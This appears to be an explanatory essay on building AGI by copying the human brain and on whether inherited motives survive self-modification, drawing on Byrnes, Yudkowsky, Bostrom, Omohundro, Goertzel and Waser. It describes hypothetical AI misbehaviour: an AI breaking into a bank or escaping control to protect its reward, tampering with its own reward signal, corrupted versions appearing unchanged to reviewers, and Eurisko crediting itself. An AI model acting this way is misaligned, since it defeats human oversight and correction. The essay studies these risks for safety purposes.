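# Copying the Human Brain to Build AGI: Inherited Motives, Self-Modification and Safety

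## What it means to copy a brain, and where motives come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do the range of intellectual work that people can. The human brain already does this work, so some researchers expect AGI to come from copying it. Others recommend copying it because they think a machine with human motives would be less alien to people. Whether such a machine would also be safe depends on where motives come from and what happens to them once the machine can modify itself.

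Today's leading AI systems are not copies of brains. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Kerema and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on what it calls general-purpose AI, and an article about the report on the German news site heise online, *AI Safety Report 2026*, gives ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Mistral as examples. Each is built around a large language model, a network that engineers first train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The general idea of many simple units with adjustable connections came from neuroscience, but nobody designed these networks to reproduce the brain's parts or drives.

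A brain copy is a possible future machine, and opinions differ on how likely it is. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has written a long series of essays on the subject. In the first, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (revised 2024), he put the chance that AGI will be brain-like enough for his work to apply at well over 50%. He granted that if systems of the present kind were five years from AGI, there would be little need for research on any other kind, but he thought that a very big "if". Much of his estimate depends on this doubt, which has become harder to justify given how fast language models have improved since 2024.

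### Three routes

Daniel Eth, then an applied physicist at Yale, set out the usual division of approaches to copying the brain in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The approaches differ in how much of the brain the builders copy and what they have to understand to do so.

In from-scratch AI (Eth calls it de novo AGI), programmers devise algorithms that produce intelligence without using the brain as a template. They need a lot of computing power and a good theory of learning or reasoning, but they do not need neuroscience. Language models are in this category.

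Brain-like AGI, which older papers call neuromorphic AGI, copies the brain's principles of learning and motivation rather than a particular person's brain. Its builders need to understand why a circuit does what it does, well enough to write a program that does the same job. They don't need to copy every part of the brain. Byrnes points to people who hold down jobs despite having no sense of smell, no cerebellum (the structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement), or only one hemisphere. He expects AGI developers to leave out whatever they can to make their work easier. The program would start out knowing almost nothing and learn from experience, as a child does.

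In whole brain emulation, or uploading, a scanner records one particular person's brain in fine detail, software turns the scan into a model, and a computer runs the model. Eth observes that this requires less conceptual understanding than brain-like AGI but more knowledge of the details. It also requires more hardware, because the computer has to simulate many small processes that a brain-like program could skip. A faithful emulation starts with that person's character, memories and attachments.

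The builders of an emulation copy a brain without understanding how it produces motives, so they must copy every detail accurately and cannot leave out the motives they don't want. Builders of brain-like AGI work from an understanding of the brain, which lets them omit unwanted motives but also means they may omit the wrong ones. The question of what to copy therefore arises mainly for brain-like AGI, while for emulation much depends on whose brain is scanned.

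The boundaries between the routes are not sharp. Eth places the simulation of a generic human brain, rather than a particular person's, somewhere between brain-like AGI and emulation. Byrnes compares the question to guessing in 1870 how flying machines would work, when "like a bird" and "like an airship" would both have been sensible answers. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds closely, but left out the flapping and used propellers, which airships already had.

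### The parts of the brain that matter for motives

Five brain regions recur in these proposals. The proposals draw on the rough outline below, and neuroscientists dispute nearly every detail of it.

The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, builds a model of the world, and people use it to recognise a face, follow a sentence or plan a journey. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep beneath it, help select among possible actions or thoughts and adjust that selection based on reward. The amygdala, a small almond-shaped body on each side of the brain, learns which sights and situations call for fear and other emotions. One much-studied patient, known as SM, has no amygdala. *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (revised 2026), the third part of Byrnes's series, describes her as more or less without negative social emotions, though her general intelligence is intact.

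The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, monitors the body and plays a large part in hunger, thirst, temperature, sex and the release of hormones. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, keeps the heart and lungs working and also contains innate reactions to the outside world. Mice, for example, appear to have a brainstem circuit that detects a dark shape growing larger overhead, which is usually a bird, and connects directly to another circuit that makes the mouse run. Having this reaction from birth protects mice that might otherwise be killed before they could learn it by trial and error.

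For motives, the important division is between what an animal learns during its life and what its genes build in. Byrnes assigns the cortex, basal ganglia and amygdala mostly to a learning subsystem, and the hypothalamus and brainstem to an innate steering subsystem. His theory is not settled anatomy, but most schemes for brain-like AGI need some such division because a builder has to know which parts to train and which to write.

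### How a child comes to want praise

An 18-month-old child fits a ring onto a peg. Her mother smiles and says "well done", and the child beams and reaches for another ring. Some months later she drags her mother across the room to look at a tower. She was not born wanting to show people towers, so she must have developed that want after birth.

Proposals for brain-like AGI usually explain motives in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. The reward function is the rule that produces the score. In a chess program, it can be a single line of code that gives one point for a win and none for anything else. In an animal, on this view, it consists of inborn circuits that respond to sugar on the tongue, a burn, cold and dozens of other things. Each of these built-in sources of reward or punishment is called an innate drive.

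In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes proposes that people also have an innate drive for approval. A child gets a pleasant signal when someone she likes or admires feels good about her, and an unpleasant one when that person feels bad about her. Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet found the groups of neurons his theory requires.

Even if the drive exists, it cannot contain the tower, or the words "well done". A newborn has no English, and the genes cannot wire a circuit to a concept that the child has yet to form. The link between the drive and the tower has to be learned, and the part of the agent that learns it is the critic, which predicts how much reward a situation or a plan will bring. Suppose that praise scores 1 and that the critic starts by valuing the plan "finish the tower and show Mum" at 0. The simplest learning rule moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards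 whatever reward arrives:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

The plan is worth 0.1 after the child is praised once, 0.19 after the second time and 0.271 after the third, and its value keeps rising towards 1. (The numbers are invented, but the rule is standard.) Before long, the thought of showing the tower has much of the value of the praise itself, and the child acts on that thought. She now has a learned desire, produced by an innate drive and her own experience.

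The same drive could have led her to want something different. Byrnes imagines a person who likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If his friends admire walkers and find books embarrassing, he will come to see the walk as what he really wants and the book as a weakness, and if his friends are bookish, the reverse. Even if a builder copied the approval drive perfectly, much of the outcome would still depend on who the machine was around.

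The evidence that the wish for praise is innate comes partly from how early it appears. According to *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* (2020), infants feel at least a little pride at approval, and shame at disapproval, within their first year. *Effects of praise from a social robot on task persistence* (Ishibashi, Shinya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether praise also changes what toddlers do. The experimenters gave 58 children aged 18 to 24 months a stacking toy whose discs had been jammed so they would not fit. A person or a small robot watched for two minutes, and in one of each child's two sessions the watcher offered encouragement every ten seconds. The children kept trying for about five seconds longer with praise, and average trying times across sessions ranged from 21 to 32 seconds. There was no detectable difference between praise from the person and praise from the robot.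 The effect of praise is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

Neither finding shows that the drive for approval is inborn. By eighteen months a child has heard a great deal of praise, much of it along with food, warmth and cuddles, and she could have learned to value praise because it came with them. If the drive is innate, engineers have to find the circuit for it and build it into the machine. If children learn to like praise because of what comes with it, a machine might learn the same from a suitable upbringing, but only if it already has the drives that make the upbringing rewarding.

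### The same learner with different drives

Byrnes illustrates this by comparing a squirrel with a human. He thinks the cortex runs a vaguely similar learning algorithm in both, and that its output is useless at first. The squirrel's cortex becomes good at squirrel life and the human's at human life, mainly, he thinks, because their innate circuits reward different things. The human brainstem might reward high social status, for example, while the squirrel's might reward burying nuts in autumn. He calls this account oversimplified, and it is, because the two animals also differ in their bodies, senses and cortex size. But the same pattern occurs in software, where one learning algorithm can master either chess or Go, depending on the data and reward that programmers supply.

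Another theorist shares Byrnes's view. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, describes its writer's 2016 proposal that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions (which measure error, while reward functions measure success) to train different parts of the cortex for the animal's way of life. The writer also praises Byrnes's synthesis, so his agreement should not count as a separate test of the view.

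The squirrel comparison, applied to machines, leads to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Byrnes's evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths can understand science, make elaborate plans and correctly answer questions about honour and justice without being moved by the answers. He concludes that general intelligence does not require social instincts. The thesis may have limits, though, because he thinks a learner that starts from nothing probably needs a drive for curiosity early in training to become intelligent at all. A machine with that drive could still lack kindness.

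Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same few means, above all resources and its own survival. Byrnes's example is an AI that gets its reward from the balance of a bank account. While the AI is weak, this arrangement satisfies its owners. A more capable version finds that it can also borrow money or break into the bank's website. It can also work out that the balance will stop rising if someone switches it off, which gives it a reason to escape control even though nobody gave it a drive to survive. The argument applies only to agents that plan ahead and care about results some way off, since a program that will complete its goal within hours has little reason to gather power.

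### Machines that change themselves

Self-modification means a system changing its own code, reward function or learned values. People can alter their motives only clumsily, with therapy, drugs or a change of friends, but an AGI that is good at programming may be able to edit the files that contain its own program. A brain-like AGI with a copied approval drive could speed up its learning algorithm and leave the drive alone. It could also delete the drive, or alter it so that the pleasant signal arrives even when nobody approves. Or it could leave the reward function unchanged and overwrite the critic's estimates.

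Building a successor also counts as self-modification. A successor is a later version of a system, designed wholly or partly by the earlier one. The original may stay unchanged, but if it hands its work to the new version, the new version's motives are the ones that matter.

Eth expects emulated people to change themselves far more readily than biological people can, and to risk value drift, a gradual shift in what they want, with every change. He also presumes that they would avoid changes that made them into agents they did not want to be. Instrumental convergence supports this, since an agent that stops wanting something will usually get less of it. But this gives an agent reason to protect whatever it wants at the time, which may be a learned desire that conflicts with the drive behind it. A smoker trying to quit, for example, would gladly lose the craving. People also don't protect their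 goals very strongly. Byrnes remarks that humans are generally content for their goals to change as they grow older, and he attributes this to the approval drive.

For each proposal to copy a brain, we therefore need to find out which human motives it would copy and whether those motives would last once the machine could rewrite them.

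## The early argument against human-like minds that rewrite themselves

An early and influential answer is that human-like motives probably would not last. Much of the argument comes from writers at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They worried mainly about self-improving AI in general. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the best-known version of the claim that brain-like AGI is the least safe route.

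### From *Creating Friendly AI* to *Superintelligence*

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led the founding of the institute in 2000, wanted a machine that would stay benevolent while it improved itself far past the human level. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for a machine that behaves in ways people would roughly call friendly. The term did not imply any particular mechanism, such as a copy of the human instincts for friendship. He ruled out safeguards that depend on the machine having limited intelligence or believing something false, because they would fail as it improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force. Safety would therefore depend almost entirely on the machine's own motives.

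His design had friendliness as the single top-level goal, and the machine would pursue other goals only as means to it. Programmers would supply statements such as "misleading the programmers is unfriendly". The machine would treat these as strong but correctable evidence about friendliness, so that it could allow for the programmers' mistakes. In humans, by contrast, something first wanted as a means can become a goal in itself. The child who drags her mother across the room to see a tower at first wanted praise, but she now wants to show the tower for its own sake.

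Yudkowsky also wanted the goal to be able to change. If a later researcher wrote a better book based on an entirely different philosophy, Yudkowsky's ideal machine would redesign itself along the lines of that book. Keeping the original values, in this sense, means letting them improve in ways that the people who wrote them would endorse, which is much harder to specify than keeping them unchanged.

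In a 2004 essay, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky listed ways to wipe out the human species, which he considered an easier problem than building a Friendly AI. One was to search AI designs for a few things that work, without necessarily understanding why, and combine them into a system that improves itself. Another was to build a system whose self-modification depends on chance and has no fixed target, as in directed evolution. A team that copied brain circuits in a hurry could do the first and perhaps the second.

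*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for a book published in 2008, argues that engineers can build reliable systems by choosing designs they understand. They can build chips that multiply reliably, for example, even though no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do. He feared that AI researchers would instead keep adding working algorithms until the whole became intelligent, and then assume that it was friendly. He thought ignorance alone was not fatal if the builders knew they were ignorant, and that the danger was mistakenly believing the machine would be kind.

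People easily fall into that belief. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, who told people stories about a computer called Uncomp, with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth. When the subjects retold the stories or answered questions about them, they tended to treat Uncomp as having human limits, such as having to do one thing at a time. People would make this mistake even more easily with a brain-like AGI, since it really would resemble them in some respects.

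In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, also of the institute, argued that giving an AI the right goals before it improves beyond human control may be the only lasting protection. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, by Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) in the same volume, collected evidence that human values are too complicated to write down. It expressly left out machines based on the human mind, for reasons of space. The evidence still matters for brain-like AGI, because a builder who copies human motives doesn't have to write them down but also copies the conflicts among them.

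In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom ranked brain-like AGI as less safe than both from-scratch AI and emulation. As Eth reports his reasoning, brain-like AGI would be messier than from-scratch AI, and so harder to align with whatever values its builders chose. It would also lack safeguards, such as compassion, that an emulation would inherit from the person scanned. Bostrom concluded that even someone who thinks emulation is safer than from-scratch AI might prefer to promote from-scratch AI, because research on emulation also brings brain-like AGI closer.

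Eth finds this reasoning sensible and draws it as a J-shaped curve. Expected safety falls at first as designs become more like a brain, then climbs well above its starting point as they approach a copy of one particular person. The curve illustrates the argument and is not based on data.

A calculation in Yudkowsky's chapter helps explain the dip, though he uses it for another purpose. If an adaptation needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only one individual in 1,024 will have the working adaptation, so complex adaptations like this have to be nearly universal in a species. The same dependence among parts makes partial copying risky. If compassion needs ten interlocking circuits, a builder who copies nine may get no compassion.

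The other half of Bostrom's ranking has held up less well, because it assumes that from-scratch AI would be tidier than a brain. Yudkowsky's chapter gives early researchers' faith in layered neural networks as an example of wishful thinking, closer to alchemy than to engineering. Today's language models are highly capable layered neural networks, and their builders still cannot read the models' goals from their internal connections. So Yudkowsky was too dismissive of what such networks could do, but his complaint about poor understanding now applies to from-scratch AI too. If both routes produce messy systems, brain-like AGI loses much of its disadvantage.

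### How a rewrite could lose a motive

The argument against brain-like AGI is that such a machine could damage its own motives while trying to become more capable, even if it never set out to become cruel.

Human motives are numerous and often conflict. Muehlhauser and Helm quote a 1984 warning from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that people imagine they have well-defined wishes when "our goals themselves are ambiguous". They also cite the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people will choose a public health programme when told how many lives it saves but reject the same programme when told how many deaths it allows. People can live with such inconsistencies, but an AGI that writes a successor has to decide which of the two preferences the successor should have, and either choice makes the successor's motives slightly different from the original's.

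Human motives do not sit in one place in the brain from which they could be copied. According to the neuroscience that Muehlhauser and Helm review, pleasure is a kind of gloss that small "hotspots" in several regions add to a sensation, while desire depends on the dopamine system. Enjoying something and wanting it therefore rely on partly different machinery. Learned desires are even more scattered, because each one depends on concepts that the cortex has built up through experience. Byrnes's division of the brain partly answers this problem, because it places the innate drives in a fairly compact steering subsystem that a builder could in principle keep separate. That would protect the drive for approval, but not what the machine has learned to do for approval or whose approval it has learned to seek.

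A change to learning can alter those learned desires without touching any drive. Take the simple rule from the example of the child, in which each experience moves the critic's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward received. Suppose that a machine has come to value helping an old colleague at 1, and that the colleague then goes through a bad patch and gives no thanks five times running. The value falls to 0.59, and the machine will probably go on helping. Now suppose that the machine, wanting to learn faster, had first raised the fraction from a tenth to a half. The same five disappointments take the value down to 0.03. The upgrade changed no drive and no stored value, but it made the machine's loyalties much less durable. (These numbers are invented, and a real brain has many ways of holding on to an attachment that a one-line rule lacks.)

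New concepts can cause similar trouble. Bostrom points out that a self-improving machine must be free to revise its understanding of the world, and that it may then find its earlier ideas about values were based on confusions. If a successor no longer uses the concept a motive was attached to, someone or something has to decide what the motive should attach to instead.

None of this would matter much if the machine or its builders could reliably test each new version before running it. Yudkowsky compares the problem to civil engineering. An engineer can say that a bridge will carry 30 tons because she picks a design whose behaviour she can calculate and adds a safety margin. She does not need to predict the behaviour of every possible structure. The builders of a brain-like AGI would have picked their design because it worked in humans. They could test a new version in many situations, but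 because they would only half understand the design, good behaviour in those tests would give limited assurance about situations nobody had tried.

### A hundred versions

A small chance of losing the values at each rewrite becomes a large one over many rewrites. Suppose that each version passes them on intact with probability 0.99, and that each rewrite is an independent trial. The chance that they survive *n* rewrites is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times:

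chance of survival = 0.99ⁿ

The chance of survival is 0.90 after 10 versions, about a half after 69, and 0.37 after 100. If the machine or its overseers catch and repair nine in ten losses before the next version takes over, the chance of loss per version falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the chance of survival over 100 versions rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 0.90. Repair at this rate allows ten times as many rewrites for the same risk, but the chance of survival still falls to 0.37 after 1,000 versions.

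All of these figures are illustrative. No AGI exists yet, so nobody has measured how often one loses its values when it rewrites itself. Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer, shares many of Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's premises, including the expectation that superhuman AI would follow fairly soon after human-level AI. But in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), he objected that they often discuss arguments that disaster is possible as if they had shown it to be likely. Quoting 0.37 as a forecast would be the same mistake.

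The independence assumption is also doubtful, and the answer depends heavily on what replaces it.

| Illustrative assumption | Chance that the values survive 100 versions |
|---|---|
| A 1% loss rate at every version, independently | 0.37 |
| The same, with nine losses in ten caught and repaired | 0.90 |
| The same, with five losses in ten caught and repaired | 0.61 |
| The design is either good (0.1% loss rate) or bad (1.9%), with equal chances | 0.53 |
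| The loss rate starts at 1% and grows by a fiftieth of itself with each version | 0.04 |
| The loss rate starts at 1% and halves every ten versions | 0.82 |

Successive versions of one design have a lot in common, so a flaw in the design will threaten every rewrite, while most rewrites of a sound design will go well. The fourth row represents this case, and it gives a better chance than the first row even though the average loss rate at the outset is the same. Most of the danger then comes from starting with a bad design, so a builder would gain more from choosing well at the beginning than from watching every later step equally closely.

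The last two rows matter more. If each version is harder to understand than the one before, the loss rate may climb, making survival unlikely. But the rate may fall if each version is better at checking its successor, and if it falls fast enough, the cumulative risk levels off. For example, if the rate halves every ten versions, the chance of survival settles at about 0.82 however many versions follow. In general, an endless series of rewrites leaves some chance of survival only if the loss rates add up to a finite total.

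Yudkowsky himself hoped the rate would fall. In 2006, proving a chip design correct took both human insight and computer search. He suggested that an AI might combine the two, inventing large designs and verifying each step with extreme reliability, and so might keep its goals stable through a great many modifications. The early argument against human-like minds is therefore partly a claim about which designs would allow such checking.

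The figures for repair also depend on an unstated assumption that whoever does the checking still has the original values. Suppose that version 12 loses its concern for strangers. When it inspects version 13, it will compare the new motives with its own, find a match and approve. An overseer who compared every version with the first would notice the change, but would have to understand both versions. The overseer might also share a blind spot with the system that made the mistake, and would then miss the same kinds of loss every time.

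Describing values as either surviving or lost is also crude, because they can shift by degrees. If each rewrite moves them one unit in a random direction, a hundred rewrites typically leave them about 10 units from the start. If some pressure keeps the changes pointing the same way, they end up 100 units away. If something pulls the values back whenever they stray, they may never get far. The replies to the early argument are mostly suggestions about what could pull them back.

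### An agent's reasons to keep its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal-seeking system will try to preserve its goals, because it judges a proposed change by the goals it has now. In his example, an agent that loves books has good reason to refuse a change that would make it enjoy burning them, because its future self would destroy what it now wants to protect. Goal preservation follows from the agent's planning and doesn't require a separate instinct.

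Yudkowsky's chapter uses the same reasoning in an example about a giant insect-like alien that lands on Earth and can re-engineer itself. Discovering how soft human skin is would not lead the alien to find humans attractive, because an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to make itself like soft skin. By the same argument, a machine with human compassion would have no reason to delete that compassion.

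This is a strong reply to the argument from successive versions if the agent has one clear goal, but a weaker one if it has a human mixture of motives. A machine that values both status and kindness could find that kindness often lowers its status. On days when status matters more to it, editing out some of the kindness will look like an improvement. The machine will judge the change by its present motives, as Omohundro says, and approve it. Goal preservation would then protect whichever motives were strongest when the machine gained access to its own code.

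An agent can also want to keep its goals and still fail, as the machine with the faster learning rate did. Wanting to keep them makes it less likely to change them deliberately and gives it a reason to look for accidental changes, but doesn't give it the skill to find them.

Omohundro also noted exceptions. An agent might deliberately add a taste for revenge and let a rival inspect its code, so that the rival believes its threats. People already seem to have something like this taste. A brain-like AGI that copied it from them would not need to add it and, by Omohundro's reasoning, might see good reason to keep it.

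### Trusting a successor

Formally specified agents also have difficulties, which weakens the contrast with messy human ones. Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky increasingly appreciated how hard it would be for an AGI to keep human-friendly values while becoming superintelligent in ways humans could not understand. MIRI began hiring mathematicians to work on the problem.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff study an agent that acts only when it can prove the action serves its goal. They want it to be able to approve a successor built on the same pattern, which could approve another, like identical tiles covering a floor. The obstacle arises with the first successor. Suppose the agent writes its proofs in a formal system T. The successor will be cleverer and meet situations the agent cannot foresee, so the agent cannot check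 its actions one by one. The agent needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves in T is true.

The agent cannot use its own formal system, T, to prove that everything T proves is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, shows that if a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof here, then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself. A system that could prove that conditional for every statement could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. The agent can safely approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but that successor must choose a weaker one again, so the systems get weaker with each generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways round the problem but no complete solution.

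A mind is reflectively stable if it would choose to keep its motives when it could rewrite them. Even a perfectly clean goal system does not guarantee this, because an agent with a single, exactly written goal could still be unable to approve another agent equal to itself. Brain-like agents would avoid this problem because, like people, they would trust a colleague or successor based on experience rather than proof. But that trust can be mistaken, so each rewrite would still carry some risk of losing the original motives, and that risk would add up over many versions. It is uncertain how much the theorem matters in practice. Goertzel wrote in 2015 that none of the institute's theorems yet had any particular implications for the practical world.

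Goertzel later approached the question mathematically in a blog post, *Approximate Goal Preservation Under Recursive Self-Improvement* (2020), which considers an agent whose goal includes improving that goal in the spirit of the original. He called his tentative conclusion amusing and not entirely reassuring. An extremely powerful AGI that had already been through many intelligent rewrites might keep its goals roughly constant in spirit. But he expected any such series to start with AGIs whose goals were closely human-like, and for these he knew of no reason why rewriting would not cause radical drift. Even if later versions keep their goals stable, they can only preserve the goals they inherit from the early ones, which may already have drifted. That he knew of no safeguard is only weak evidence that drift would happen, but it is notable because he generally thinks the dangers are exaggerated.

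### Whether stable minds are rare

Yudkowsky doubts that we can guess what an AI will want, partly because so many kinds of mind are possible. He pictures a vast map of possible minds on which all humans occupy one tiny circle, and says two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. If a self-modifying machine left the human circle, it could end up with almost any kind of mind.

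Mark Waser of the Digital Wisdom Institute disputed this in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (2014), a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He doubted that the space of stable minds is nearly as large as Yudkowsky believes. Evolution, he noted, has ratchets (changes that are hard to reverse) and attractors (arrangements towards which different lineages tend to move). If minds have attractors too, a design that drifts a little may settle back to where it was. Safety then depends on how many dangerous attractors lie near the starting point. People know the region around the human mind better than any other, which is a reason to make the first AGI more human-like.

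Waser argued that sociability is an attractor, a state toward which intelligent minds tend. Omohundro had predicted that AIs without explicit goals to the contrary would behave like human sociopaths in their pursuit of resources. Waser answered in 2008 that any intelligence with enough foresight would see that ignoring other people's interests works only until "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman replied in 2010 that the villagers are no threat to a sufficiently powerful machine. Waser responded that many diverse minds do better together than one immense one, so sociable minds would always win eventually. He conceded that few others were convinced, and that a badly designed machine could be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem.

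That concession weakens the argument considerably. An attractor can keep a mind where it is or draw it somewhere else, but a stable state need not be a benevolent one. The evolutionary evidence comes from creatures that reproduce, compete and depend on one another. A single machine editing its own code may face none of those pressures. Waser himself warned that a machine's similarity to people could lead designers to overlook risks that people are protected from because they can't completely modify themselves.

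He proposed copying that inability by giving the machine moral emotions it could not edit, since guilt and shame restrain people partly because nobody can switch them off. His example of what happens without such a barrier was Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko invented its own rules of thumb and scored each one's worth. One new rule quickly reached nearly the highest possible score, and Lenat's team found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. Another rule was meant to delete all machine-made rules because they were terrible, but it happened to be among the first that Eurisko deleted. The team finally protected a small layer of code from changes by the rest of the program.

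Eurisko shows that unrestricted self-modification can corrupt a system's standard of success without any plan to do so, and that sealing off some code can stop it. But Eurisko was a primitive program without human-like motives, so it provides no estimate of how often an AGI would lose its values. The seal also might not hold against a capable AGI. Waser cites Yudkowsky's view that walling off a machine's goals would not work for long. One difficulty is that a machine that cannot edit its own guilt may still be able to write a successor without any.

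Waser also objected to Yudkowsky's design, because a single top-level goal protects people only if it contains no contradiction and nobody can replace it, by accident or malice. An error in that goal would affect everything the machine did. A human-like mind with several independent moral emotions might lose one and still feel the others. Yudkowsky's single goal may be less likely to fail at each version, while Waser's mixture of emotions may make each failure less complete. Neither had figures to show which effect is larger.

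### Slow rewriting, with people involved

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and Joel Pitt took a more practical approach. They doubted that any method could guarantee a friendly AGI, so they looked for ways to improve the odds. Two of the nine concern moral education. They would give the machine the capacity to acquire ethical knowledge, and teach it through rich interaction suited to its stage of development. They also recommend stable, hierarchical goal systems, which brings them closer to Yudkowsky than his disputes with Goertzel suggest. Three more proposals are social: linking AGI tightly with the "global brain" of people and computer networks, encouraging people with divergent views to build consensus, and creating a community of AGIs that support one another. They say the theory of AGI ethics should advance alongside the software.

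The most direct answer to the argument from successive versions is to make the early stages of self-improvement slow and involve people closely in them. Fewer versions would pass between inspections, and the people checking them would still have the original values. The early versions are also the ones people are most likely to understand. If the machine learned from those inspections how to examine its own successors, the loss rate might fall soon enough to keep the total risk small.

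The remaining proposal, to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later, seems to conflict with the others. Goertzel and Pitt reasoned that the same ideas would develop more slowly on the hardware of 2012 than on faster machines later, leaving more time to watch. Each hardware improvement since then has weakened that argument. Competition may also make slow development hard to sustain, since a developer who inspects each version for a month may lose to one who inspects for a day.

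Bostrom describes an arrangement that could do some of the inspecting from inside the system. It suits a group of human-like agents that start with good motives and want to become more intelligent. They would try each enhancement on a few members first. A panel of members without the enhancement would study the effects, and the others would receive it only if the panel found no corruption. Corrupted members would get no further enhancements and take no part in important decisions.

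This keeps reviewers with the original values in place for at least one round, which version 12 could not do when it inspected itself. But the reviewers would be judging minds more capable than their own, and a corrupted mind might be clever enough to appear unchanged. Once the group adopts an enhancement, the next reviewers will have it too, along with any fault the first review missed, unless some members stay unenhanced permanently.

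## Copying the basal ganglia and amygdala

In the early argument, human-like motives are a weakness in a machine that can rewrite itself. In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017), David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly instead thought that a machine modelled on human motivation would be easier to understand, and that people could bring it up to care about them. O'Reilly and Herd build computer models of the brain circuits that choose actions and learn from reward. Learning from reward could attach a machine to its teachers, but it could also give the machine wants that nobody planned.

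### How the circuits choose, remember and learn

The basal ganglia help decide which of several possible actions goes ahead. A toddler with a stacking toy could reach for the next ring, look round at her mother or throw the ring across the room. By default, the output cells of the basal ganglia fire steadily and hold all these movements back. In the usual model, the striatum, which receives most of the incoming signals, contains "Go" cells that release one action and "NoGo" cells that keep it held back. If a burst of the chemical messenger dopamine comes just after an action, it strengthens the Go connections that were active, so the toddler becomes more likely to repeat what worked. A dip in dopamine strengthens the NoGo connections.

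A similar arrangement can control what she keeps in mind. Cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, can hold information by continuing to fire after the sight or sound has gone. They need to hold "the red ring goes next" while a dog barks, and drop it once the ring is on the peg. O'Reilly and Michael Frank built a model of this, called PBWM in the Stanford course notes *Research Discussions*. In the model, the basal ganglia work as a gate that keeps the old information in place until it opens and lets new information replace it. Dopamine trains the gate much as it trains the choice of movements, so a machine built this way would learn from reward what to think about as well as what to do.

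The amygdala attaches value to events. If a wasp stings the child, the connections between the sight of wasps and the fear response get stronger, so the sight alone frightens her next time. The amygdala also learns about good things. Her mother's footsteps can come to excite her before any praise arrives, and in models from O'Reilly's group this learned reaction reaches the dopamine cells and makes them fire in a burst.

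Many dopamine cells respond to the difference between what happened and what the brain expected. The textbook formula for this difference, the prediction error *d*, is:

d = r + gV(next) − V(now)

Here *r* is the reward just received. V(now) is the critic's estimate of the total reward to come from the situation the agent was in, and V(next) is its estimate for the situation that followed. The number *g*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose r = 1, g = 0.9, V(next) = 3 and V(now) = 2. Then the error is d = 1 + 2.7 − 2 = 1.7, which means things went better than expected. With a learning rate of 0.1, the critic adds a tenth of the error to its old estimate, and V(now) rises from 2 to 2.17.

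The simpler rule in the earlier example of the child and the tower had no term for what comes next. With that term, an event can gain value even if it brings no reward itself. If we set *r* to 0 and leave the other numbers alone, *d* is still 0.7, because the event leads to something good. Value can spread backwards from praise to the tower, then to the rings, and then to the cupboard where the child's mother keeps them. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, a 2019 chapter by Herd, Read and the same two colleagues, gives the pursuit of money as an example of a want that people learn like this. It notes that the neuroscientist Read Montague has called this ability a human "superpower".

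The formula leaves out how people adopt goals and work towards them. In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) objected that models in this tradition treat an animal as passively shaped by its past rewards and punishments. O'Reilly, in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, divides goals among several loops that connect the striatum with different areas of the frontal cortex. One loop represents outcomes that matter to the body or the emotions, another represents plans of action, and a third combines these into an overall judgement of worth. Builders who wanted human-like motivation would have to copy parts of the cortex along with the basal ganglia and amygdala.

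The builders would also have to supply the reward, *r*. In Byrnes's *Two subsystems*, the striatum and amygdala help to learn V, while *r* comes largely from the innate steering subsystem. If he is right, a perfect copy of the basal ganglia and amygdala would learn extremely well but start out with almost no motives. The machine's character would depend heavily on how its builders wrote *r*, and most of the 2017 paper's safety proposals are about how to write it.

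### Reasoning from human psychology

Jilk and his co-authors argue that comparisons with people are legitimate and even necessary for an AGI that copies human cognition. For other kinds of AGI, they accept the usual warning from writers on AI safety against anthropomorphism, which means assuming that a machine will think and feel like a person. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, summarise the practical benefit of such comparisons, which is that builders could use what psychologists know about human drives to anticipate dangers and plan the machine's training.

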